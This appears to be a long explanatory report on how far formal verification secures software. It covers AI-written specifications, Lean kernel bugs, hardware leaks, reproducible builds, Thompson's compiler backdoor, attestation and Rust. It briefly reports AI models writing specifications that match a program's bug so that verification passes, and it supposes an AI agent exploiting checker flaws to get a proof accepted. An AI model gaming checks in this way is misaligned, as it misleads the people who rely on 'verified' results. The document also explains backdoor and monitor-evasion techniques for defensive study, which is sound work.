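Most of the bad specifications did not make a faulty program look correct. Faulty programs passed verification in 185 of 2,709 cases, or about 7%, and in 111 of those the model had copied the program's mistake. But verification also failed for most of the correct programs, succeeding in only 277 of 1,500 cases. Faulty programs therefore made up 185 of the 462 successful verifications, or 40%. This share depends on how many of the programs tested were faulty. If half had been faulty, it would have been about 27%, which is still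 far too high to treat "verified" as "correct".

Letting the models revise their work in response to the verifier raised the overall share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29%. Revision didn't help every model, because a failed proof doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong, and a model may change the specification until it matches the bug.

Vempaty and colleagues show that an acceptance rate can mislead. They had Claude Opus 4.7 follow an earlier method for writing verified programs in Dafny. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those had no postcondition. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification, though some of the others with postconditions may have had useful ones written directly into the code. The method's sample program had no postcondition, so the model was probably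 imitating it.

The researchers' own system required every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 15% on another. Weak specifications may explain some of these failures, as may errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

### Has the bottleneck moved?

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, now run the verification company Proofcraft. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI writes the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus similarly argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. Both pairs' companies sell verification expertise, so they benefit if customers agree. Kleppmann, by contrast, thinks that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof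 by hand, and that losing subtleties when AI translates between English and formal language "seems like a manageable risk".

The available figures mostly support Kleppmann on the length of specifications. The SymCrypt project's formal standards and hardware descriptions are about a sixth as long as its Rust code, and HACL*'s specification of SHA-256 is less than a third as long as the code. Cadar and Roychoudhury write that specifications are often much longer than the code, but the 200,000 lines they give for seL4 are mostly proof, which a proof checker can check for the reader.

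A short specification can still be hard to get right. The contest programs in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 33 lines, yet the models wrote many unfaithful specifications for them. Writing precise specifications also takes effort. Tweag (2026) describes a small project in which a specialist in formal proof constrained AI-written code with tight specifications. The project did not convince him that this was an efficient way to program.

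The argument from generic properties is stronger. One definition of a normal exit served for 239 entry points, and one definition of equivalence served for 1,276 translations. A mistake in such a definition would affect every proof that uses it, but experts can study it closely because they only have to do so once. These properties also cover many real attacks. Memory errors, which a single general definition could largely address, make up about two thirds of Anthropic's public records.

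Most of the rest are logic errors, which generic properties don't cover, so the warning from Andronick and Klein applies fully to them. Keles adds that people trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because other researchers had reviewed them and built on them for years. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is far more than reviewers can examine that way. A company that buys a verified login system therefore has good reason to ask who reviewed the specification and which planted bugs made the proof fail.

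## What can go wrong when the proof is valid?

Even a carefully reviewed specification protects users only if the trusted base works as assumed in the proof. Parts of the trusted base, including proof tools and hardware, have failed in practice.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace it by 3*n* + 1 when it is an odd number *n*. Lean accepted Kumar's proof because of a bug in its kernel, so the conjecture remains open.

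The bug was in how the kernel checked definitions of data types. A type can have parameters, as in "list of numbers", and a definition can include a parameter that it never uses. When an author nested one type inside another, the kernel built a simplified type that left out the unused parameters. It therefore never checked the expressions the author had supplied for them. An invalid expression could then lead to a proof of False, a statement that is never true and from which any theorem follows.

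Lean normally checks these expressions before they reach the kernel. An author could bypass that check only by using a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel. A forum post by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's work to a small proof of False and reported the bug on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later.

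According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug also worked against comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking proofs from possibly dishonest authors. The best remaining defence was a checker written by somebody else, such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel had missed, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept that expression, and so it accepted Kumar's proof.

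Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was a port of the official code. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes proofs that parts of this checker are correct. That work had exposed an earlier kernel bug, but the partial proofs didn't prevent this one.

In August the developers fixed more kernel bugs. One false proof also got past nanoda, but according to Lean's release notes, lean4lean is believed not to have the bug that let it through. An up-to-date nanoda would have caught the July error, and lean4lean would probably have caught the August one. Running several checkers helps most when they were written independently.

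Some of the August fixes concerned software beneath the kernel. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this count could overflow, much like the sum in the original buffer check. The resulting memory error could be used to prove False. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

AI models helped find several of these bugs. OpenAI's internal models found one kernel bug, and an OpenAI agent produced two ways to exploit it. Patrick Hulin had found another with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's July notes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw outside the kernel, in Lean's handling of text, that made Lean display check marks next to a nonsensical proof. The company found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

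A bug in a proof checker's kernel means that the kernel could have accepted a false theorem, but it doesn't create a vulnerability in any verified program. An honest author is unlikely to send malformed definitions straight to the kernel by accident. The danger is greater if a supplier wants to pass off bad software as verified, or if an AI agent looks for any way to get its proof accepted. Once the bug is fixed, anyone who has the proof can recheck it with the corrected kernel.

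### The code around the verified part

A verified program usually relies on unverified code to send messages and write files. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several machines. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

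| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new version |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after a seven-line change disabled its protection against duplicate requests |
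| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. Verdi's server, for example, read from the network once and treated the result as a client's whole request. Networks can deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when it tried to interpret the first piece. Another bug was a vulnerability in the usual sense, because it let a client hide extra commands inside the data of a single request.

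Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months without finding a bug in the verified protocols, but found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four unverified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were mature products with many more features. But a plausible explanation for the difference in protocol bugs is that a verified component violates its intended property only if the program contains a bug and the specification or proof tool has a matching flaw that hides it, while in unverified code the program bug is enough.

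The researchers also built tests for the places where verified and unverified code meet. The tests duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes and produce false error reports. They detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Verifying more of the system also helps. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no bugs in its connecting code.

The same problem occurs in software that people use. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. DeepMind's proof about Signal assumes that components of this kind are correct. The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in a specification.

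In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied to the early findings that no bugs had been found in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, disputes this. They disagree partly about what counts as verified code. Kobeissi includes wrong specifications and false proofs, and users who rely on the word "verified" have good reason to care about those too.

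Bhargavan and Kobeissi agree that the unverified parts need close attention. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use, the HACL* developers twice found errors in their specifications. More often, users found bugs in the handwritten C that connects the library to different machines. The library has about 1,800 lines of this code, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified source. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but Amazon documented the limits of its proofs and reran them more systematically.

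### When the model and the program differ

A tool that translates a program into a form suitable for proof can also introduce errors. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines hax, Cryspen's tool for translating Rust into the proof language F*. The examples are demonstrations that Symbolic Software wrote, not bugs in released software.

A valid proof may rely on a model that handles integer overflow differently from the released program. Rust programs normally halt on overflow in test builds but wrap around in release builds, and Hax models the version that halts. An overflow in a check like the original buffer check would therefore halt the program in the model but let the attacker's request through in the released version.

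In another example, the programmer told the tool to assume a false statement, which makes everything after it provable, as an impossible precondition does. In a third, the model leaves out what an operation does. The proof library specifies that rotating the bits of a number gives another number, but not which one, so an encryption program that rotates by 15 places instead of 16 would pass.

F* accepted all three examples. Symbolic Software suggests modelling the arithmetic of released programs and checking assumptions for contradictions. It acknowledges that hax works as claimed for simple calculations and loops with fixed limits. Proofs about the binary avoid hax's translation step.

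### Leaks that a model without time can't express

Most program proofs don't cover how long a program takes to run, so they can't rule out a timing leak like the one in the password check.

Speculative execution, which Spectre exploits, creates a less obvious leak. While a processor waits for a value from main memory, it predicts the outcome of the next test and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results.

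Suppose an attacker asks the program with the repaired buffer check for a byte outside the buffer. While waiting for *size*, the processor predicts that the check will pass and reads the byte. If the next instruction uses that byte to choose one of 256 entries in a table, the processor reads that entry too. When the check fails, the processor discards both values, but a copy of the chosen entry remains in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker who can measure how long each entry takes to read can work out the byte.

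The theorem about the check is still true in its model, which carries out one instruction at a time and never guesses. A proof has to include what an attacker can observe if it is to exclude the leak. Constant-time proofs do this with a condition of the following form, where *p* is the public input and *s* and *s′* are any two secrets:

*Leak(p, s) = Leak(p, s′)*

In proofs that a program doesn't leak secrets, such as those for HACL*, a leak is usually defined by the branches the program takes and the memory addresses it uses, but that list may be incomplete. In late 2023, for example, researchers disclosed KyberSlash, a timing flaw in the reference version of the Kyber encryption algorithm. On some processors, the time a division took depended on the secret, even though the branches and addresses stayed the same. Symbolic Software (2026) says it found the same flaw in its own Kyber library.

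A compiler can also turn constant-time source code into a binary that branches on secrets. Bhargavan says Cryspen doesn't prove that its compiled library is free of such leaks. Developers can instead prove properties of assembly code, or measure the finished program. Philipp tested some of his cryptographic programs with two timing tools and had the agents fix any failures, but he stresses that this doesn't prove there are no leaks. To rule out Spectre-type leaks, *Leak* must also include what the processor does while guessing, which manufacturers rarely document in full.

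An operating system can limit how much information leaks between programs through timing. The seL4 researchers designed a method for this called time protection. The kernel gives programs separate parts of the shared cache, clears other traces when it switches between them, and makes each switch take a fixed time. This works only if the processor lets the kernel clear or divide everything that can hold a trace, and many processors don't. Programs on different cores can still detect each other's use of the connection to main memory.

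Engineers can look for timing leaks in a chip's design before manufacture, when mistakes are much cheaper to fix. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this still takes a lot of manual work, though AI models have begun to help. In the paper's case study, AI agents tested part of an open-source NVIDIA chip design and found that it forwarded 30 of 31 requests without checking the sender's permissions. Whether an attacker could exploit this depends on the rest of the chip, because another part may do the checking. Hardware proofs therefore also depend on assumptions about neighbouring components.

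### Memory that changes by itself

A proof of memory safety assumes that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in rows of cells that must be refreshed regularly. If a program accesses one row often enough, cells in neighbouring rows can lose their charge before the next refresh, which changes the bits they hold. This lets a program alter memory it has no permission to use. In 2015, researchers at Google used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux computer.

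Error-correcting memory typically repairs one changed bit in a group of 64 and detects two, but may miss three. Many newer memory chips refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, though researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that defeat this protection. A proof could allow for a limited number of changed bits, but it would have to assume that the limit holds. Verifying the chip's logic doesn't help, because that proof also assumes that stored bits don't change on their own.

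### Settings, threads, memory limits and people

Some assumptions can become false long after the proof is finished. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, lists several: the program has enough memory, nothing else changes its variables, and outside services keep responding in the same format.

**Memory** ran out on a Verdi server that was helping another server catch up on more than 500,000 requests. A function generated from verified code called itself so many times that the server used up its working memory and crashed. The proof didn't cover memory use. IronFleet's developers had proved that every message fits into a network packet, so proofs can cover some limits, but bounding all the memory used by a system of many machines is harder.

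**Concurrency** can undermine even the repaired buffer check. Suppose one thread checks a request for 32 bytes, and another changes *len* to 4,000 before the copy begins. The program then copies using a length it never checked. It can prevent this by making a private copy of the request before checking it, or the proof can cover every order in which the threads' steps may occur. None of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied was multithreaded, so their results provide little evidence about how well proofs handle concurrency.

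**Configuration** can be verified separately. Dark Reading describes Amazon tools that check every possible network or access request against a rule such as "no Internet access". But the documentation has a section just to define "public", and the tools covered only a few major services at the time of the article. They could miss a program that combined two permissions to copy data from a private store to a public one.

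**Operators** can break a guarantee that would otherwise hold. One Verdi bug made a server crash every time it restarted after an incomplete disk write. An administrator could recover the server by deleting the last entry in the log, but deleting the wrong entry would lose data. Software can limit such mistakes by requiring a second person's approval or keeping a backup, but some people must still have the authority to repair the system.

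### Does proof only move the attack?

If attackers can exploit all these assumptions, verification might only change where they look for weaknesses. Will Wilson, co-founder and chief executive of the testing company Antithesis, is sceptical about relying on proof. Inc. Russia reports him as saying that proof doesn't protect against hardware faults or user errors. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more flaws in the code.

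Wilson sells an alternative to proof, but his experience is consistent with what Fonseca and colleagues found. However, it is hard to tell whether the proofs failed or didn't cover the flawed parts without knowing which properties Antithesis had proved and where the flaws were. Antithesis gives a clearer example in Raft, a protocol with a formal specification whose implementations still had bugs. Most of those implementations weren't verified, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in Verdi's, which was. Antithesis also acknowledges that implementations of such a protocol would have far more bugs without a formal specification.

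Supporters of verification can reply that a proof leaves fewer places to search for flaws and makes many of them explicit as assumptions. Developers can then test those assumptions or prove them too, as the seL4 team did when it extended its proof from the C code to the binary. Developers can also test proof tools. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes two searches for errors that Alive2, a tool for checking compiler optimizations, had failed to report. The searches found very little, though the author suspects that such errors remain in some less-tested features.

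The formula for an attacker's chance of success helps show when shifting to flaws outside the proof would cancel the proof's benefit. Suppose a component has 20 flaws, the defender has a 95% chance of removing each one, and the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one that survives. The attacker then has a 40% chance of getting in. If a proof eliminates 15 of the flaws, and the attacker concentrates on the other five and finds every one the defender misses, his chance falls to 23%. It would return to 40% only if the proof left ten flaws. Under these assumptions, an attacker who doubles his chance of finding each surviving flaw is still worse off unless at least half the flaws lie outside the proof.

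The calculation treats all flaws alike, but many programs rely on some of the same assumptions. A flaw in a popular processor could expose millions of verified systems at once. However, timing and memory attacks usually require the attacker to run code on the same machine or make many precise measurements, so they are often harder to use than a malicious picture file. The existing evidence therefore suggests that proof does more than move attacks to other parts of the system, at least for remote attackers and well-tested connecting code. The evidence is weaker for the deeper layers, because Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the operating system, hardware and core proof tools.

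The HACMS tests couldn't separate the effect of proof from that of a better design. To do that, researchers could give equally capable AI attackers the same time and budget to attack a verified system and an unverified one with the same features and layout. They would have to count successful attacks on the whole system, including its hardware and operators, and record which assumption failed each time. Repeating the test with newer models would then show whether fixing those assumptions makes successful attacks rarer, or whether attackers keep finding new ones to exploit at the same rate.

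## How can a user check that the running program is the one that was verified?

Suppose the developers of the picture viewer publish its source code with a proof that it is memory-safe. Before a user can run the viewer, someone must compile the code and deliver the binary, and the user's machine must load it. An attacker who interferes with any of these steps doesn't need a flaw in the verified code.

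| Step | What the user takes on trust | Evidence that can replace the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The builder used the published source | Other people compile it and get the same binary |
| The compiler | It adds nothing of its own | A check with a second compiler, or a compiler built up from a tiny program |
| Delivery | Everybody gets the same binary | A public log of all releases |
| Running on somebody else's computer | The computer runs that binary | A report signed by its processor |
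| The processor | It works as designed and keeps its keys secret | Very little so far |

### Building the same binary twice

*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the binary bit for bit. Two people can then check whether their binaries match by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that in practice differ whenever the files do.

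Many programs fail this test for harmless reasons. A build tool may write the current time into the binary, so that two builds a minute apart differ. It may record the folder it worked in, which may be /home/alice on one machine and /home/bob on another. It may pack files in whatever order the disk lists them. These differences don't change what the program does, but they can hide a change that does. Developers remove them by using a fixed date, leaving out folder names and sorting the files. Debian, a major Linux distribution, also records the build environment of each package so that others can recreate it.

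Levsen helps run a service that rebuilds Debian's packages and compares them with the ones Debian distributes. On 9 May 2026, 97.2% of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs matched in forky, the next version of Debian, and 95.6% matched in trixie, the current one. Only 82.7% of trixie's security updates matched, but the mismatches came from just 15 source packages. Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, also runs a harder test that deliberately varies the build environment. In that test, 95.4% of forky's packages are reproducible and 3.3% are not, and most of the rest failed to build.

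Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that new packages must be reproducible to enter the branch that becomes the next release, and that packages already there must not become less reproducible. Older packages that are not reproducible can stay for now, and the release team can grant exceptions.

Users can run a small tool that counts the unreproducible packages on their own system, which in Levsen's example found 60 out of 2,268. Most users won't rebuild packages themselves, so they rely on whoever did. Levsen encourages others to set up rebuilding services so that users don't have to trust him alone. If several unconnected organizations rebuild a package and get the same binary, an attacker would have had to corrupt all of them to tamper with it.

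### Thompson's compiler

Rebuilding doesn't help if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because they will all get the same corrupted binary. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how such a compiler could escape notice. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, did it in three steps:

1. He changed the C compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password that he knew. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would have seen this.
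2. He therefore added a second change. When the compiler recognized its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source.

From then on, the corrupted compiler produced another corrupted compiler even from clean source code. A person could read the source of both the compiler and the login program without finding anything wrong. A proof about the login program's source code would not have revealed the problem either.

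*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Thompson did plant such a compiler, though it never left his organization. The people using it noticed that it grew by one byte each time somebody recompiled it, because of a bug that a more careful attacker would avoid.

### Checking the compiler

Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check the first. Call the suspect compiler A and the second one T. In the simplest case, A's makers built it by compiling its source code with A itself. The check goes like this:

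1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, B, consists of different instructions from A, because T translates in its own way. But it should do what A's source code describes.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B both do what the same source code describes, so they produce the same output from the same input. C is therefore identical to A, bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's changes, C lacks them, and the comparison shows a difference.

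T can be slow and can even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect this check. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose T after the attack. The comparison works only if the compiler gives the same output every time, so it depends on reproducible builds. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one.

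A compiler that passes diverse double-compiling can still be harmful, but the harm must be visible in its source code. In 2016, for example, developers found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. The test wouldn't typically catch this.

The second compiler also has to be substantially different from the first. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, got identical results on three Linux distributions. Wheeler welcomes this but points out that all three used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

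Another approach is to build the compiler up from a program small enough for a person to check. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) describes how the Linux distribution Guix starts with a 357-byte program that turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. The program's own source code is a list of such pairs with comments, so a person can compare it with the binary by hand. Guix counts the binary as source code for this reason. The program builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and the sequence continues through a simple C compiler and an old version of GCC to more than 22,000 packages.

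People still have to read the source code of all these tools. In 2023, Guix also needed a 25-megabyte binary, about 70,000 times the size of the seed, to run the first builds, and the process ran on an existing Linux kernel. An attacker could have hidden malicious code in the binary or the kernel.

### Signatures and public logs

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed it since, but not which source code it was built from. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and the counterfeit added malicious code to the apps they built. Wheeler cites an estimate of more than 4,000 infected apps. The developers signed the apps themselves, and Apple accepted them into its store.

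A developer could also sign a special version of the viewer and send it to one person, perhaps because a government demanded it. Everybody who rebuilt the public version would find nothing wrong.

A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list of the hashes of all releases, to which its operator can only add. The user's device refuses any program that isn't on the list, so the special version has to be listed too. The operator combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash remains, which the operator signs. To show that a release is among a billion entries, the operator sends about 30 hashes, and the device uses them to recompute the final one without downloading the whole list. A similar calculation shows that a newer list still contains everything in an older one.

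A dishonest operator could show one list to the victim and another to everybody else. To catch this, independent observers have to compare the final hashes that different people receive.

Logs expose attacks but don't prevent them. If a thief steals the developers' key and logs a malicious version of the viewer, devices will install it. The developers can find the entry and warn users, but only if they are watching the log, and some users may already have lost data. If the developers themselves are dishonest, somebody else has to analyse the binary, and some users may again lose data before the attack is found. Levsen lists logs as future work for comparing the results of Debian's rebuilding services.

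### Asking a distant computer what it runs

A user can compute the hash of a program on her own disk. She can't do that on a cloud company's server, and if she asks the server, a hacked server can lie. Remote attestation has the processor answer instead:

1. **Measurement.** When the server starts, code built into the chip computes the hash of the next piece of software before running it. That piece does the same for the one after it. The processor stores the resulting hashes where later software can't rewrite them.
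2. **Report.** The processor puts these hashes in a report, along with a public encryption key that belongs to the server. It signs the report with a private key that the software can't read. A random number from the user or an expiry date prevents anybody from reusing an old report.
3. **Checking the signature.** The user's device confirms that the signature is valid and that the manufacturer has certified the signing key as belonging to a genuine chip.
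4. **Comparison.** The device compares the hashes with published values. If they match, it encrypts the user's data with the server's key, so that only that server can read it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works on this principle. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple lists the hashes of the server software in a transparency log, and the user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software is on the list. Apple has promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of listing it so that researchers can examine it, but they may find a problem only after people have used the software for weeks.

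The user still has to trust Apple, which makes the chips, certifies their keys and writes the iPhone software that does the comparison. Apple has published the source code of only some of the components, so researchers have to study binaries for the rest.

Attestation identifies the software that a server loaded, but that software may have flaws. If an attacker exploits one while the server is running, the hashes from start-up stay the same. A proof that the software can't be taken over would help, and the user could use attestation to check that the server had loaded the proven version.

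### Attacks on the hardware

The processor has to keep its signing key secret even from the people who own the server. In papers from 2025 and 2026, university researchers showed that somebody with physical access could defeat this protection on widely used Intel and AMD server processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it stores in memory, but the same data in the same location always looks the same when encrypted, and the processor doesn't check that it gets back the latest version. By watching or manipulating this traffic, the researchers could learn secrets, in some cases including signing keys. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000.

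An attacker with a stolen signing key can produce a valid report for software that isn't running. Intel and AMD responded that their protection isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. A remote hacker can't carry out these attacks, but a data centre employee could, and cloud companies offer attestation so that customers don't have to trust those employees.

The experiments did not use Apple's servers. Apple says it inspects the hardware before use and hides who sent each request, which makes it hard to steer one person's data to a tampered server. These measures reduce the risk, but users can't check most of them from a phone.

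Thompson warned that a backdoor gets harder to detect the closer it is to the hardware. Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could in principle apply to chips, but two chips are much harder to compare than two files, and contracts often bar chip makers from seeing the complete design.

### What a proof about the binary removes

If a proof is about the binary, as in the two projects from autumn 2026, users can rerun it on the exact file they have, without trusting the compiler or knowing whether the build was reproducible. They can stop trusting the compiler only for the properties the proof covers. A proof that Thompson's login program accepts only the right password would fail, but a proof that it never crashes would succeed, even though the program lets in an intruder.

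The proof checker is also a compiled program, so a corrupted compiler could recognize it and make it accept a false proof about a particular file. Running several checkers, built with different compilers on different machines, makes this attack much harder. Users still need evidence that the proven file is the one that runs, so signatures, logs and attestation remain necessary.

### Watching a closed app

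These checks are much harder if outsiders can't get the source code or the binary. WhatsApp, for example, doesn't publish its source code. Even open-source apps can be difficult to check on an iPhone. Wheeler quotes a complaint from Telegram that Apple encrypts the apps in its store, so nobody can extract the program for comparison without breaking the phone's protections.

In *From Specs to Apps*, Said, Naska and colleagues (2026) checked what such an app does while it runs. They wrote a model of the Signal protocol as a set of rules. One rule lets an app set up a shared key only after it has checked the signature on the other person's keys. They used the verification tool Tamarin to prove that the first shared secret in the model stays secret and that the two people can confirm each other's identity, unless an attacker has stolen certain keys or broken the underlying mathematics.

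Said and colleagues then recorded the cryptographic and network operations of Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web. A second program, the monitor, compared each operation with the rules and reported any that the rules didn't allow. They didn't need WhatsApp's source code, because they could intercept the relevant functions in the browser. Building the WhatsApp model, connecting it to the app and running the experiments took three person-weeks. In Signal Desktop, monitoring added an average of 0.30 milliseconds to the 2.76 milliseconds it took to prepare a message.

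To test the monitor, they introduced faults:

| Fault | Did the monitor detect it? |
|---|---|
| The app skips a signature check | Yes |
| The app uses a key without generating a new one | Yes |
| The app sends a secret key in an extra message | Yes |
| The app adds a secret key to a message as a new field | Yes |
| The app hides a secret key in the text of a chat message | No |

The monitor missed the last fault because it has no rule about the text of messages, since users can write anything in them. A dishonest app could send its keys to anybody in that text. Monitoring therefore helps against mistakes, but not against a company that wants to cheat. It also covers only what happens while somebody is watching, and users have to trust the browser and the code that records the operations.

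Both apps passed on the recorded runs, but Said and colleagues had adjusted the models until they fitted, which weakens this evidence. The first Signal model lacked a step that the app performs, so they added it. They derived the WhatsApp model entirely from recordings of the app. De Millo and colleagues worried about specifications being adjusted to fit the program, and that concern applies here, although Tamarin's proofs provide some independent evidence that the rules are sound. Said and colleagues also had to simplify the models for Tamarin, and justified most of the simplifications only informally.

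The monitor revealed that Signal Desktop sends read receipts through the ratchet, while WhatsApp Web handles them separately. WhatsApp Web therefore mixes in fresh secrets less often, and a conversation may take longer to become secure again after somebody steals its keys. Said and colleagues found no attack based on this and don't conclude that WhatsApp is less secure.

The study examined a version of WhatsApp Web from November 2025. Whenever WhatsApp renames or rearranges the intercepted functions, somebody has to find them again before the monitor can check the new version.

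## How much protection do isolation and memory-safe languages give without full proof?

Most programs don't come with a proof that a user could check, but their developers can still make them safer with less work than a proof takes. A memory-safe language rules out most memory errors, and isolation limits what an attacker gains from the flaws that remain.

A recent Android flaw shows how memory-safe languages and isolation could each help. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that Google's November update fixed a buffer overflow in C++ code that makes preview images of photos and videos. An attacker might have been able to take over a phone without its owner tapping anything, and 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer get updates. If the code had been written in a memory-safe language, the faulty write would have stopped the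 program. Strict isolation would have limited the attacker to controlling little more than the preview code.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

In Rust, every piece of data has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the memory. Passing data to a function normally makes that function the new owner:

```
let picture = load("cat.png");
show(picture);   // show now owns the picture and frees it when done
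save(picture);   // compiler error: picture has moved
```

A C program could free the picture's memory in the second line and still use it in the third. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly data an attacker chose. The Rust compiler rejects a program that does this.

A function can also borrow data without becoming its owner. At any moment, either any number of borrowers can read the data or one borrower can change it. For example, a program might keep a reference to the third item in a list while it adds another item. If the list has outgrown its space, the program has to move it, and the reference then points to freed memory. The compiler rejects this code because adding an item requires exclusive access to the list. The same rule stops one thread from changing an ordinary variable while another is using it. A second thread could otherwise defeat the repaired buffer check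 this way.

The compiler applies these rules before the program runs, so they don't slow it down, but positions in a list usually need a check at run time. Suppose a Rust programmer made the same mistake as in the original buffer check. In a release build, the sum would still wrap around and the request would still pass the check. But Rust would compare the requested range with the real buffer before copying and stop the program, so the attacker would get a crash instead of 32 bytes of secret data.

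### What unsafe code gives up

Some code can't follow these rules. A driver may have to write to a fixed hardware address, for example, and Rust can't check a C library that a program calls. Programmers put such code in blocks marked "unsafe". Cook, Delmas and colleagues explain in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* that these blocks allow five extra operations, such as following a pointer that the compiler doesn't track. All the other checks still apply, but the programmer is responsible for using these operations correctly, and a mistake can corrupt memory that safe code elsewhere relies on.

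Nearly every Rust program depends on some unsafe code, because the standard library has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 that are safe to call but use unsafe code internally. Bae (2026) reports in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to find several memory errors in the library, including some that a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. Bae traces the errors to three mistaken assumptions: that other code won't halt partway through, that user-supplied functions are correct, and that the underlying system behaves as expected. For instance, a library routine might take an item out of a list, call a user's function and only then record the removal. If the user's function halts, the removal isn't recorded, and the cleanup may free the item twice.

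Byron Cook's group at Amazon and its partners want to prove that the standard library has no such errors. They run a public contest with cash rewards, but in 15 months contributors wrote only 725 proof set-ups by hand with the main tool, and the library has 33,955 functions. The group then built a program that calls each function with symbolic values (which stand for all possible inputs) and uses a model checker to look for errors. This succeeded for 11,970 functions, about 35%.

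Those proofs cover errors such as out-of-bounds access, but not data races or violations of Rust's rules about overlapping pointers. The automatic tool also skips generic functions, which work with many types of data. Users' own code usually enters the library through generic functions, so the tool probably misses many errors of the kinds Bae found.

The Rust compiler also has known flaws in its type system that let safe code break memory safety. The Rust Project's *Project Zero* sets the goal of fixing all of them.

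### Android's results

Google now writes much of its new Android code in Rust but has left a lot of old C and C++ in place. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%. That share can also fall because people find more flaws of other kinds, so the number of memory errors per line of code is more informative.

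Google found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. Android's memory allocator had put off-limits areas around the buffer, so the overflow would only have caused a crash.

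The gap is so wide that its uncertainty hardly matters, even though a single flaw is a weak basis for a rate and researchers have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. For Rust to be only ten times safer, those five million lines would have to contain about 500 memory vulnerabilities. About 4% of the code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as C, they alone would contain about 200.

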